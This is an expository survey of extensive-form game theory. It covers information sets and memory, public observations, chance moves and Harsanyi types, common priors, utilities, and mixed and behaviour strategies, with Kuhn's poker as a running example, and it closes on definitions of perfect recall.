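The choice of completion affects even basic statements about what players know. In one of their examples, Player 1 chooses A or B, Player 2 chooses C or D without seeing that choice, and Player 1 then moves again knowing both choices. Each of Player 1's final nodes starts a subgame, a part of the tree that is a game in its own right. The original tree doesn't determine whether everyone knows which subgame has begun. This is common knowledge under the most informative completion, but under the least informative one Player 2 remembers only C or D and does not know.

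### Messages and memory

Battigalli and Generoso also object that an information set doesn't distinguish forgetting something from never having observed it. In one of their examples, Alice has left home and doesn't know whether she locked the door. The model puts "locked" and "not locked" into one information set. The same drawing would represent a person whose door locks itself silently at random and who has forgotten nothing.

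Battigalli and Generoso argue that the rules of a game should be describable without reference to the people who play it, and call this the separation principle. Economists already treat tastes this way, first writing down how much money each player wins and then adding the players' attitudes to risk. Battigalli and Generoso argue that memory should also be described separately from the rules. Kuhn describes perfect recall (the condition that players never forget what they knew or did) by saying that each player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember", but Battigalli and Generoso find it unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering.

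The replacement has two layers. The first is the rules, which determine what message, if any, each player receives after each sequence of actions. The latest message also tells the player which actions are available. A player's personal history is the ordered record of their own actions and messages, and two nodes are indistinguishable under the rules when they give the player the same personal history. The second layer describes the player's memory by assigning to each personal history every personal history the player might mistake for it.

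A player can receive a message without having a move to make. Battigalli and Generoso call such a player alert but inactive. In the committee, Dave cannot tell whether Ann passed him the matter directly or Bob and Chloe both voted D, but only because nobody writes to him when Ann consults them. If he were told just that "Ann has moved", he could tell the two cases apart by counting his messages, since he would get one in the direct case and two in the other.

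Some combination of messages and memory can produce any classical game, including one with forgetful players, and often several can. In a casual game of chess, nobody reminds the players of earlier moves, while an online platform displays the full record. If the players remember perfectly, both versions give the same information sets, and the two-layer model mainly adds detail. The model is useful mainly for players who forget, as chess players do.

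### Public and private observations

Computer scientists ran into the same gap while writing programs for poker. In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) introduced the factored-observation stochastic game, or FOSG. In each state of the world, the active players choose actions, possibly at the same time, and the game moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the actions. Each player then receives a reward and two observations, a private one and a public one that goes to everybody. A player's own actions and observations, in order, form their information state, and all the histories with the same information state make up one information set. Since every step produces observations for every player, each player's information sets cover the whole tree, including its terminal nodes.

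In Kuhn's poker the private observation is a player's own card, and the public observations are the checks, bets, folds and calls. At the history QKkb, Player 1 must respond to a bet. Player 1's set is {QJkb, QKkb}, as before, and Player 2 now has a set there too, {JKkb, QKkb}. The public set contains all six histories that end with Player 1 checking and Player 2 betting. If nobody shows a card at the end, the 55 histories fall into ten public sets, the root alone and nine sets of six.

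Public information is the part of common knowledge that arrives in a way that makes it obviously common knowledge, such as a card placed face up or a remark made aloud to the group. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a friend who would gladly pick you up from the airport. You know this, and the friend knows you would like it, but unless the two of you have talked about it, you should probably take a taxi. Working out what is common knowledge can require long chains of reasoning about other people's reasoning, whereas public information can be read directly from the record.

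*Rethinking Formal Models* shows that one cannot, in general, recover the public part of a game from its classical tree, because two games with different public sets can reduce to the same classical game. Reasonable rules for rebuilding it also go wrong. *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (2018) groups histories when a player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions. Before Player 2's first turn in Kuhn's poker there is nothing to compare, so the rule groups all six deals together, as if Player 2 hadn't looked at the card. Kovařík and colleagues applied a rule of this type to one simple betting sequence in Texas hold'em, the standard form of poker. It produced five public states instead of the expected twelve, and those five did not match the rounds of the game.

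Kovarik and Lisy set out to repair the extensive form but ended up recommending that people abandon it. The later paper supports the milder conclusion that the classical definition is missing some data but can keep its tree. Any FOSG can be unrolled into a tree, with information sets for every player at every history and a partition into public sets. Deleting the public sets and the information sets of players who are not acting leaves a classical extensive-form game. Every classical game arises this way if its players have perfect recall and its moves fit a consistent timetable.

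The FOSG is restrictive too, because everyone observes something at every step and players can therefore always count the steps. In the committee game, Dave would notice whether one step or two had passed before his turn. A modeller can prevent this by adding an empty step after Ann passes him the matter, the device von Neumann and Morgenstern needed in 1944.

### Which analyses need the additions

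Strategies, the strategic form, Nash equilibrium and sequential equilibrium use only the information that players have when they move. A player who is waiting cannot act on news, and the information set at their next turn already reflects whatever they remember of it. Battigalli and Bonanno point out that perfect sequential equilibrium, a refinement by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, is an exception. Its solutions can change when one adds information sets with only one available action.

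Other analyses depend on the missing information. In a self-confirming equilibrium, players' beliefs only have to agree with what they observe when they play repeatedly, so it matters what they see at the end of the game. If Player 1 always folds the Queen to a bet and Player 2 never shows their card after a fold, Player 1 may never find out how often Player 2 bluffs. Models of suspense or dread must specify when a person learns bad news, even if the person can do nothing about it. The missing information also matters in models where a group can agree to change its plans mid-game only once it is common knowledge among the members that the change benefits them all.

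The FOSG arose from work on solving large games in pieces. After a public check and bet in Kuhn's poker, both players can mostly ignore the tree outside the six histories in that public set, but the probabilities of those histories still depend on how the players would have acted earlier. Poker programs used this kind of decomposition before the formal model included it. They relied on facts about the particular game, such as how the cards are dealt, which made their methods hard to carry over to other games.

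## How do moves by nature represent chance and private facts?

The formal definition treats nature as player 0, but nature has no payoffs, no information sets and no strategy to choose. It moves according to fixed odds that all the players know. These odds can differ between chance nodes, so they can depend on the players' earlier moves, but nature never responds to incentives. In Kuhn's poker, the dealer counts as nature only while shuffling honestly. A dealer who took bribes would have payoffs and choices, and would therefore be a third player.

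Nature's behaviour is fixed, so its contribution to the probability of any result can be separated from the players'. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use the standard definition, in which the probability of reaching a terminal node is a chance factor times one factor for each player. The chance factor is the product of nature's probabilities along the path. For example, in the solution of Kuhn's poker given earlier, Player 1 may check a Queen, Player 2 bluff with a Jack, and Player 1 call. Nature contributes 1/6, Player 1 contributes 1 × 1/3 and Player 2 contributes 1/3, so the probability of this play is 1/54. The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so a modeller has some freedom over where to put the chance moves.

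### Moving a die roll to the root

Suppose Player 1 offers a ticket for either 2.50 or 4.50. A die is then rolled in view of both players, and Player 2 decides whether to buy the ticket, which a bank redeems for the number of units shown on the die. If the price is 2.50, Player 2 buys when the die shows 3 or higher, so Player 1 earns 1.67 on average. If the price is 4.50, Player 2 buys only when it shows 5 or 6, so Player 1 earns 1.50 on average.

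The same game can also be drawn with the die roll first. Nature then moves at the root, which has six branches. Player 1 has six nodes, all in one information set, because Player 1 still sets the price without seeing the roll. Player 2 still sees both the price and the roll, and so has twelve information sets of one node each.

| | Roll after the price | Roll at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 39 | 43 |
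| Terminal nodes | 24 | 24 |
| Player 1's pure strategies | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2's pure strategies | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Nodes in the largest information set | 1 | 6 |

Each play in one tree matches a play in the other with its first two steps swapped, and both plays have the same probability and payoffs. The rearrangement therefore preserves the strategic form and the Nash equilibria. This holds only because Player 1 can't see the roll. If each of Player 1's six nodes were its own information set, Player 1 would have 64 pure strategies and could charge 4.50 after a 5 or a 6 and 2.50 after a 3 or a 4, for an average of 2.33.

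The rearranged tree no longer has perfect information, although the players know exactly what they knew before. The part of the tree after the price is also no longer a subgame.

A modeller can move every chance event in a finite game to the root of the tree, with each result hidden from the players until the original game would reveal it. If the odds depend on a player's choice, the root needs more branches. For example, if Player 1 chooses whether to roll a fair die or a loaded one, nature has to roll both dice at the start, and each play uses only one of the results. The tree grows from 15 nodes to 109.

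### From unknown payoffs to an unseen move

Everything so far assumes that the players know the rules and each other's payoffs. But two firms that compete on price usually don't know each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called these first-order, second-order and higher-order expectations, and blamed the endless regress for the lack of progress on such games.

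Harsanyi replaced the regress with a lottery. Before anyone chooses, nature draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only their own type. A type includes everything the player knows privately about their own payoffs and about the other players. In the two-firm example, Harsanyi uses four chance events. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. A firm that doesn't know its rival's costs is then a firm that hasn't seen one of nature's moves, which information sets can already represent.

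Players can also be unsure what their actions will lead to, or which strategies an opponent has. Harsanyi reduces all of these cases to uncertainty about payoffs. For example, an army may not know how many guns the enemy has. In the model, the enemy can fire any number of guns but gets an extremely low payoff for firing more than it owns. If nobody knows some fact, such as next year's demand, the modeller averages the payoffs over its possible values.

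The new game is a fair substitute only if it gives every player the right beliefs. Let R(t, s) be the probability that nature gives a player type t and gives the others the types s. A player of type t must then assign s the probability

R(t, s) / (sum of R(t, s′) over all possible s′),

and this must equal what that player believed in the original situation. Harsanyi postulates, and does not prove, that two games that match in this way are equivalent. The reason he gives is that a rational player treats a personal probability exactly like a known frequency of the same size. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed that any Nash equilibrium of the new game yields what he called a Bayesian equilibrium point of the original one.

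### An applicant and an employer

An employer considers an applicant who is able with probability 2/3. Able applicants hold a degree with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.3. The employer sees whether the applicant has a degree but cannot see ability.

```
Nature
 |-- able (2/3) ------> Nature
 |                       |-- degree (0.9) -----> Employer, set D   (3/5)
 |                       |-- no degree (0.1) --> Employer, set N   (1/15)
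 |
 |-- not able (1/3) --> Nature
                         |-- degree (0.3) -----> Employer, set D   (1/10)
                         |-- no degree (0.7) --> Employer, set N   (7/30)

At each of the four employer nodes: hire or reject.
```

The numbers on the right are the probabilities of reaching each node. The employer has two information sets, D and N, with two nodes each. At D, the formula above gives ability a probability of (3/5) / (3/5 + 1/10) = 6/7. At N, it gives (1/15) / (1/15 + 7/30) = 2/9.

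Suppose that hiring an able applicant is worth 2 to the employer, hiring anyone else is worth −2, and rejecting is worth 0. The expected payoff of hiring is then 10/7 at D and −10/9 at N, so the employer should hire only applicants with degrees. This policy earns an average of 1 per applicant, while hiring everybody would earn 2/3.

The applicant never moves and only collects a payoff, so the employer would face the same problem if nature decided the applicant's ability after the employer's decision. In a tree drawn this way, nature first draws "degree" with probability 0.7, the employer sees the result and decides, and nature then makes the applicant able with probability 6/7 after a degree and 2/9 otherwise. Every information set in this tree has one node.

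Nature's draw of ability can no longer be delayed once the applicant can act on private knowledge of it, because the applicant's decision then depends on the draw. Suppose that applying is a choice, that able people with degrees always apply, and that a fraction r of the other degree-holders do. An applicant with a degree is then able with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1r), which is 6/7 if r = 1, 12/13 if r = 1/2, and 1 if r = 0.

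### Complete and perfect information

Harsanyi warns against confusing incomplete information with imperfect information. A game has incomplete information when some player doesn't fully know the rules, including the payoffs, and imperfect information when some player doesn't fully know the earlier moves, including nature's.

| Game | Chance moves | Complete information | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
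| Chess | no | yes | yes |
| Backgammon | yes | yes | yes |
| Rock-paper-scissors | no | yes | no |
| Kuhn's poker | yes | yes | no |

A game with dice can have both complete and perfect information. In backgammon, both players know the rules and the odds (1/36 for each double and 1/18 for every other roll), and they can see the whole board and the dice when it is their turn. They don't know future rolls, but that doesn't make their information incomplete or imperfect.

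The firms with secret costs don't fit in the table, because without complete information there is no agreed tree to classify. After the transformation, the firms are like players of Kuhn's poker, where a player's type is their card. Economists still call such games "games of incomplete information", a term that Rapsch calls paradoxical.

### Whose probabilities are they?

The formal definition gives each chance node a single probability distribution, so all players must start from the same probabilities, known as a common prior. Any later differences between their beliefs then come only from what each has seen. This assumption is harmless for a die roll but strong for an applicant's ability or a rival's costs.

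Some sets of beliefs do not fit any common prior. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) discusses an example by the economist Faruk Gul. Player 1 knows whether it is raining. Player 2 doesn't know, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Player 1 considers these two numbers equally likely. Everything except the weather and which probability Player 2 holds is common knowledge. Now consider a ticket that pays the following amounts, in cents.

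| | Player 2 gives rain 0.4 | Player 2 gives rain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

Player 1 knows the row and gives the columns equal weight, so the ticket is worth 11 cents to Player 1 whatever the weather. Player 2 knows the column, and the ticket is worth 12 cents to Player 2 in either column. The two can't have a common prior, because the ticket's average value under that prior would have to be both 11 and 12 cents. Player 1 could sell the ticket to Player 2 for 11.5 cents, and it would be common knowledge that both expected to gain.

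Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, showed that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, suggests that the best argument against common priors may be that people publicly disagree all the time. Morris also asks why economists let people differ in their tastes but not in their probabilities. According to Rapsch, Aumann pointed out in other work that players who randomise may well assign different probabilities to the same event, and that their behaviour can still be a kind of equilibrium.

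Harsanyi defended the common prior partly on practical grounds. He showed that it is essentially unique where it exists, and argued that analysts should look for one unless they have a special reason not to. He also interpreted the players as coming from large populations containing people of every type. The prior then represents what an outside observer would know from the players' shared information alone. This interpretation is convincing for an employer who can look up how many graduates do well, but less so for two firms that meet once in a new market.

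In *Why Common Priors*, Robin Hanson (2001) defends common priors by considering where priors come from. He argues that two people must have the same prior if both believe that the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. People with different priors must therefore also disagree about how they got them. The argument seems right, but people do disagree about the origins of their priors, for example when each thinks the other had a biased upbringing.

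A deeper objection is that a prior may not mean anything here. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, accept that types are harmless. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that any coherent sequence of first-order, second-order and higher-order beliefs corresponds to a type in a model that one can take to be common knowledge. But their construction provides only the beliefs that each type holds, and no prior from which those beliefs came. If two people both know a fact, and neither knows whether the other knows it, the model needs a state in which the fact is false. Both people know that this state is not real. Asking what probability they gave it "before" they knew anything presupposes a moment that never occurred. (For a card game there really is such a moment, just before the deal.)

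Bonanno and Nehring reply that a common prior has a meaning without any earlier moment. For two people, it roughly means that they do not knowingly disagree about any aspect of their beliefs, such as the expected value of a ticket. This makes the assumption intelligible and shows how demanding it is. Bonanno and Nehring are less sure that their extension of the idea to three or more people is equally natural.

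A common prior rules out certain patterns of common knowledge, but no finite list of what players think about each other's beliefs can refute it in finite models where their priors differ but give positive probability to the same states. For any such model and any number N, some other finite model has a common prior and exactly the same beliefs up to order N.

### Scenarios instead of a fictitious player

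Even with an agreed prior, making nature the first player is odd because, as Harsanyi admits, it seems to require each player to exist for a while without knowing their own type, and to choose a plan at that stage. An applicant would have to decide what to do if able and what to do if not, before finding out which they are.

Selten suggested a version that treats every type as a separate player. Kuhn's poker would then have six players, one for each card that each of the two original players could hold. All six choose, and a lottery then selects the two whose choices count. Harsanyi notes that this version also works when the players' beliefs do not fit a common prior. Its drawback is that it adds four fictitious players to the game.

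Rapsch's 2025 thesis removes nature from the list of players. It starts with a set of scenarios, each of which determines everything the players do not control. The employer's problem has four: able with a degree, able without one, not able with a degree, and not able without one. Each scenario has its own small tree, in which the employer hires or rejects, so the game is a forest of four trees. A "random move" links the corresponding nodes across the trees to show that they are the same decision in different circumstances. The employer receives a signal about the scenario, which in this example distinguishes the two scenarios with a degree from the two without.

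Probabilities come afterwards, as each player's own beliefs about the scenarios. An employer who thinks that 2/3 of applicants are able can play the same game as an applicant who thinks that 9/10 are, so a common prior is an optional assumption. Signals can also represent deliberate randomness. A player who wants to bluff one time in three can look at a private die, and "bluff if it shows 1 or 2" is an ordinary plan that depends on a signal.

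For a finite game, using scenarios instead of a nature player mostly changes the interpretation, since a modeller who wants a common prior can put the scenarios back at the root as nature's first move. Rapsch also accepts that, under mild conditions, a nature player can produce any random sequence in discrete time. The main mathematical gain is in continuous time, where nature's choices can fail to determine a unique result. For example, to generate Brownian motion, the standard model of a randomly jittering path, a nature player who remembered its past moves would have to choose at every instant, and its strategies need not lead to exactly one path. A modeller could avoid this by making nature forgetful, but Rapsch considers it odd to ask what nature remembers at all. In his version, each scenario contains a whole path, and the players learn more of it as time passes.

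## What do the payoffs mean, and how do players compare plans?

When nature moves, a single plan can lead to several terminal nodes with different probabilities. To choose between two plans, a player therefore has to compare two lotteries, or probability distributions over terminal nodes. The payoffs that make this comparison possible are utilities in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They are not amounts of money, although the calculations for Kuhn's poker have so far treated the two as the same.

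### What a utility measures

Let p and q be two lotteries, where p(z) is the probability that p gives to terminal node z. Player i likes p at least as much as q exactly when

Σ p(z)·uᵢ(z) ≥ Σ q(z)·uᵢ(z).

In 1928 von Neumann simply replaced gains with expected gains. Osborne notes that his later book with Morgenstern gives conditions on a player's preferences under which a function uᵢ with this property exists. Roughly, the player must rank all lotteries consistently, no outcome may be so good or bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery must not reverse their ranking.

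In principle, we can measure a player's utilities by offering gambles. If the player's best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, the utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the player is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

Player 1 faces this kind of choice when holding the Queen against a bet. Folding loses 1 for certain, while calling wins 2 or loses 2. The table shows three possible sets of payoffs for Player 1.

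| Lose 2 | Lose 1 | Win 1 | Win 2 | Player 1 calls if the probability of a King is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3/4 |
| −17 | −7 | 13 | 23 | 3/4 |
| −4 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

All three rows rank the four outcomes in the same order. The second row is the first multiplied by 10, plus 3, so it describes the same player. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes that player's preferences, but any other transformation does. The third row describes a more cautious player, who hates losing 2. Player 2 can make the player in the first two rows indifferent about calling by betting every King and bluffing with a third of the Jacks. To make the cautious player indifferent, Player 2 would have to bluff with every Jack.

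Each player's payoffs can be rescaled separately, so comparing Player 1's payoffs with Player 2's means nothing in this theory. Whether the payoffs add up to zero also depends on the scale. If Player 1 uses the second row and Player 2 keeps the original payoffs, the sums are no longer zero, but every decision stays the same. If Player 1 is the cautious player, no rescaling makes the sums zero again.

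A player needs only a ranking of the terminal nodes to compare plans when the game has no chance moves and the player is certain which pure strategies the others will use, because each plan then leads to a single terminal node.

Expected utility is a strong assumption about how people choose. Many people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. No utilities fit both choices. With the utility of winning nothing set at 0, the first choice requires u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25·u(3,000) > 0.2·u(4,000), the reverse of what the second choice requires.

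The second pair of gambles can be drawn as a tree in which a chance move ends the game with nothing three times in four and otherwise offers the first pair. Someone with these preferences would plan to take the gamble for 4,000, but then choose the certain 3,000 if the game continued. Players who maximise expected utility and remember everything they knew and did never change their minds in this way. A plan that is best at the start is still best at every information set that the player had some chance of reaching. This is a large part of the justification for comparing whole plans in advance.

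Behaviour alone does not reveal the payoffs, because a choice depends on both payoffs and beliefs. If Player 1 folds the Queen to a bet, this could be the cautious player, who thinks there is a 60% chance of a King, or the player in the first row, who thinks there is a 90% chance.

### Stakes paid during the game

Only terminal nodes have payoffs, but poker players pay as they go. Since exactly one path leads to each terminal node, a modeller can add up the payments along it. These are Player 1's payments when Player 1 has the Queen and Player 2 the Jack:

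| Play | Ante | Bet or call | From the pot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check, check | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 |
| check, bet, fold | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| check, bet, call | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| bet, fold | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| bet, call | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |

For a player who cares about risk, the modeller first adds up the money and then converts the total into a utility. Converting each payment separately would give a different and usually wrong answer. If players prefer to be paid early, the modeller can give later payments less weight before adding them up.

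The ante is the same in all thirty plays. Treating it as money already spent adds 1 to each of Player 1's payoffs. This raises Player 1's expected payoff in equilibrium from −1/18 to 17/18 but doesn't change any decisions. Multiplying both the ante and the bet by ten doesn't change any decisions either.

Changing the bet relative to the ante does affect play and payoffs. Kuhn solved the game for an ante of a and a bet of b. When the bet is smaller than the ante, Player 1 always bets the King, sometimes bluffs with the Jack, and loses b²/(6(2a + b)) on average. With an ante of 2 and a bet of 1, that is 1/30. When the bet is at least twice the ante, bluffing is too expensive. Player 1 then always checks, Player 2 bets only with the King, and both players average zero.

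### Games and game forms

A game form is a game without its payoff functions. It specifies who can do what, when and with what information, and what happens as a result. In the game form of Kuhn's poker, a terminal node carries an outcome such as "Player 2 pays Player 1 two units". If a parent plays a child and wants to lose, the game form is the same as for two gamblers, but the payoffs differ, so the game is different. The players' strategies depend only on the form.

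Miller (2007) argues in *Power in Game Forms* that electoral systems, constitutions and other procedures for collective decisions should be represented as game forms rather than games. A constitution determines how votes become decisions, but not what the voters want.

Some properties apply only to game forms, which leave the players' preferences open. A form is straightforward if every player, whatever their preferences, has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other no matter what the other players do. Under a straightforward voting rule, nobody needs to guess how others will vote. Miller credits Allan Gibbard with explicitly introducing game forms in 1973, when he proved that every straightforward form with three or more outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one player decides the outcome. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), Gibbard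 studied forms in which each combination of strategies leads to a lottery over outcomes, as in a tree with chance moves.

### Instructions that nobody will carry out

A pure strategy assigns one available action to each of a player's information sets. In Kuhn's poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, so each has 2⁶ = 64 pure strategies.

Some of Player 1's strategies include instructions that the strategy itself makes irrelevant. A strategy that bets the King on the first turn must also include a choice to fold or call after checking the King and facing a bet, although a player who follows the strategy never reaches that situation. Merging strategies that differ only in such instructions leaves three options for each card: bet, check and then fold, or check and then call. This gives the 3³ = 27 plans mentioned earlier. Player 2 never moves twice in a play, so none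 of Player 2's 64 strategies merge.

The following example shows why a plan lists idle instructions. A tenant whose lease is about to end can renew or threaten to move out. After a threat, the landlord can refuse to negotiate or offer a lower rent. If the landlord makes an offer, the tenant can accept it, or leave anyway and use it to bargain for a better flat elsewhere. Each payoff pair lists the tenant's payoff first.

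```
Tenant
 |-- renew ............................. (2, 3)
 |-- threaten --> Landlord
                   |-- refuse .......... (0, 1)
                   |-- offer ---> Tenant
                                   |-- accept ... (3, 2)
                                   |-- leave .... (4, 0)
```

Working backwards, we find that the tenant would leave after an offer, because 4 is more than 3. The landlord would therefore refuse, since refusing gives the landlord 1 and offering gives 0. A threat would then give the tenant 0, so the tenant renews.

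The tenant's full strategy is "renew, and leave after an offer". The second half is never carried out, but renewing is the best choice only because of it. If the second half were "accept an offer" instead, the landlord would do better to make an offer, and the tenant would then do better to threaten.

Calling "leave after an offer" part of the tenant's plan is odd, because a tenant who has decided to renew doesn't need to plan for an offer. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists usually describe a strategy as a plan of action but do not use it as one, which causes confusion. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both the plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, "leave after an offer" describes what the landlord expects the tenant to do, which is the tenant's reason for renewing.

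If that is right, we should be careful about saying that players choose their strategies, because the tenant does not choose what the landlord expects. In a game with more than two players, describing the tenant by a single strategy also assumes that all the other players expect the same thing of the tenant, even after the tenant has done something surprising.

A player's expectations are hardest to justify after another player makes an unexpected move. Suppose renewing were worth 5 to the tenant. A landlord who received a threat would know that the tenant had given up 5 for at most 4. The tenant might have made a mistake, have different payoffs from those in the tree, or not be maximising anything. Working backwards still assumes that the landlord expects the tenant to choose the best option at the next node.

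*Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) addresses this by separating what players do, which is a fact about the world, from what they plan, which is a set of beliefs about their own behaviour. An action can then be unintentional, and other players can ask whether it was. Players reason as they do when working backwards if they plan optimally, believe that the others will follow their plans from now on whatever they have done so far, and all of this is common belief. In the example, the landlord would treat the threat as a slip by a tenant who still plans to leave after an offer. Separating actions from plans makes the assumption clearer, but the landlord could just as reasonably conclude that the tenant's payoffs are different.

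### From the tree to the table

Once every player has chosen a pure strategy, only nature's moves remain uncertain. Kuhn's poker has six possible deals, so each pair of pure strategies leads to six of the thirty terminal nodes, one for each deal.

- Player 1 bets the King and checks the other cards. After a check and a bet, Player 1 calls with the Queen and folds the Jack.
- Player 2 calls a bet, or bets after a check, only with the King.

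| Deal (Player 1's card first) | What happens | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| JQ | check, check | −1 |
| JK | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| QJ | check, check | +1 |
| QK | check, bet, call | −2 |
| KJ | bet, fold | +1 |
| KQ | bet, fold | +1 |

Player 1's payoffs over the six deals add up to −1. Each deal has probability 1/6, so Player 1's expected payoff is −1/6, a loss three times the equilibrium loss of 1/18.

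This pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. Player 1 should fold the Queen to a bet, because Player 2 never bluffs, and should bluff with the Jack, because Player 2 folds the Queen to a bet. With both changes, Player 1's expected payoff rises to +1/6.

The strategic form is the table of all such results. It lists the players, the set Sᵢ of pure strategies for each player i, and each player's expected payoff for every combination of strategies. For Kuhn's poker, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells. Merging reduces these to the 1,728 mentioned earlier. *When do two different trees describe the same game?* covers what this table leaves out.

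Nothing in the tree lets players commit to their strategies before the game starts, although the table makes it look as if they do. A tenant who could sign a promise to accept any offer would do so, because the landlord would then make one and the tenant would get 3 instead of 2.

### Two ways to randomise

Player 1's strategy in the worked example guarantees at least −1/6, and no other pure strategy of Player 1 guarantees more. No pure strategy of Player 2 is guaranteed to keep Player 1 below +1/6. The gap between these two values closes when the players can randomise.

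Strategy A is the one in the worked example. Strategy B bets the Jack and the King, and checks the Queen and folds it to a bet. The table gives Player 1's expected payoffs from A and B against four strategies of Player 2. In all four, Player 2 bets or calls with the King, folds the Jack to a bet and checks the Queen after a check.

| | Player 2 never bluffs with the Jack or calls with the Queen | Only calls with the Queen | Only bluffs with the Jack | Does both |
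|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1/6 | 0 | 0 | +1/6 |
| B | +1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| A two times in three, B one time in three | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 | −1/18 |

The bottom row is a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies. To play it, Player 1 can roll a die before the deal, then play A on a 1, 2, 3 or 4 and B on a 5 or 6. Player 2's other 60 strategies do no better against this mixture.

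A behaviour strategy instead gives a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set, with independent draws. The behaviour strategy that matches this mixture bets the Jack one time in three, and otherwise checks it and folds to a bet. It checks the Queen and calls a bet two times in three. It always bets the King.

The two strategies are slightly different plans. Under the mixed strategy, a die roll that makes Player 1 bluff with a Jack would also have made Player 1 fold a Queen, while the behaviour strategy makes these choices independently. This difference never appears in play, because Player 1 holds only one card. Kuhn's twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for Player 1 similarly reduce to seven behaviour strategies.

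A behaviour strategy in this game needs only six independent probabilities, whereas a mixed strategy before merging needs 63, one fewer than the number of pure strategies. But mixed strategies make expected payoffs easier to work with, because a player's expected payoff is then a weighted average of cells. Under behaviour strategies, it contains products of that player's own probabilities, such as the probability of checking times the probability of folding afterwards. Farina calls this a major drawback of behaviour strategies because it makes the payoff harder to maximise.

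In equilibrium, folding the Queen to a bet and calling with it are equally good for Player 1, so Player 1 has no reason to call exactly two times in three. Osborne offers another interpretation of these proportions, in which many people drawn from large populations play the game. Two thirds of the people in Player 1's role might always use A and the rest always use B. No individual randomises, but Player 2 faces the same odds.

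Osborne also describes a 1973 result by Harsanyi. Suppose each player's payoffs differ slightly and randomly from those in the tree, and only that player knows by how much. One person playing as Player 1 might slightly enjoy calling, and another might slightly dislike it. Each then typically has a single best action, and as the differences shrink, their combined behaviour approaches a mixed equilibrium of the original game. Almost all mixed equilibria can be approached this way. The result explains how nearly indifferent people could produce the equilibrium proportions without trying to, but not how a population would reach the equilibrium.

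To convert a behaviour strategy into a mixed one, each pure strategy is given the product of the probabilities of the actions it names. Converting a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy uses, at each information set, only the pure strategies that allow the player to reach it. Each action's probability is the share of their total probability that belongs to the strategies choosing that action. If the total is zero, any probabilities can be assigned there. Both conversions work in Kuhn's poker, but whether they work in other games depends on what the players remember.

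## Must players remember what they knew and did?

In Kuhn's poker, Player 1 can choose a complete plan at random before the deal or make a separate random choice at each information set, and Player 2 cannot tell the difference. This works because Player 1 forgets nothing. At the second turn, Player 1 still knows the card and remembers checking on the first move. Kuhn named this property perfect recall. Most of game theory assumes it, and several standard results fail without it.

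### Three definitions that agree

Kuhn's 1953 definition of perfect recall requires that if a player's pure strategy allows the game to reach one node of the player's information set, it allows the game to reach every node of that set. Selten's 1975 definition requires that if one node of a player's information set comes after a certain action by that player, every node of the set comes after that action. Actions at different information sets count as different. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition requires a player to have the same experience at every node of an information set, where experience is the ordered list of the information sets the player has passed through and the actions they took there.

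Suppose Player 1 forgets the card after checking. The six nodes where Player 1 faces a bet then form one information set, and the game fails all three definitions of perfect recall. The strategy "bet the Jack, check the rest" allows the game to reach QJkb but not JQkb. Checking with a Queen can lead to QJkb but not to JQkb. Player 1's experience also differs between the two nodes, because Player 1 started from a different information set in each.

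Game theorists have long used the three definitions interchangeably, but Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger found little work showing that they are equivalent. Their 2017 proof shows that each definition implies the next and the last implies the first.

1. Under Kuhn's condition, exactly the same pure strategies are compatible with every node of an information set.
2. Suppose Selten's condition failed, so that node x came after some action and node y, in the same set, did not. Some strategy that avoids the action would still allow the game to reach y but not x, which contradicts step 1.
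3. Applying Selten's condition to each of the player's earlier actions gives all nodes of the set the same past, as Osborne and Rubinstein require.
4. If the pasts are the same, a strategy that names the right actions for reaching one node names them for all the others, which is Kuhn's condition again.

The proof also covers games that never end and games with infinitely many actions.

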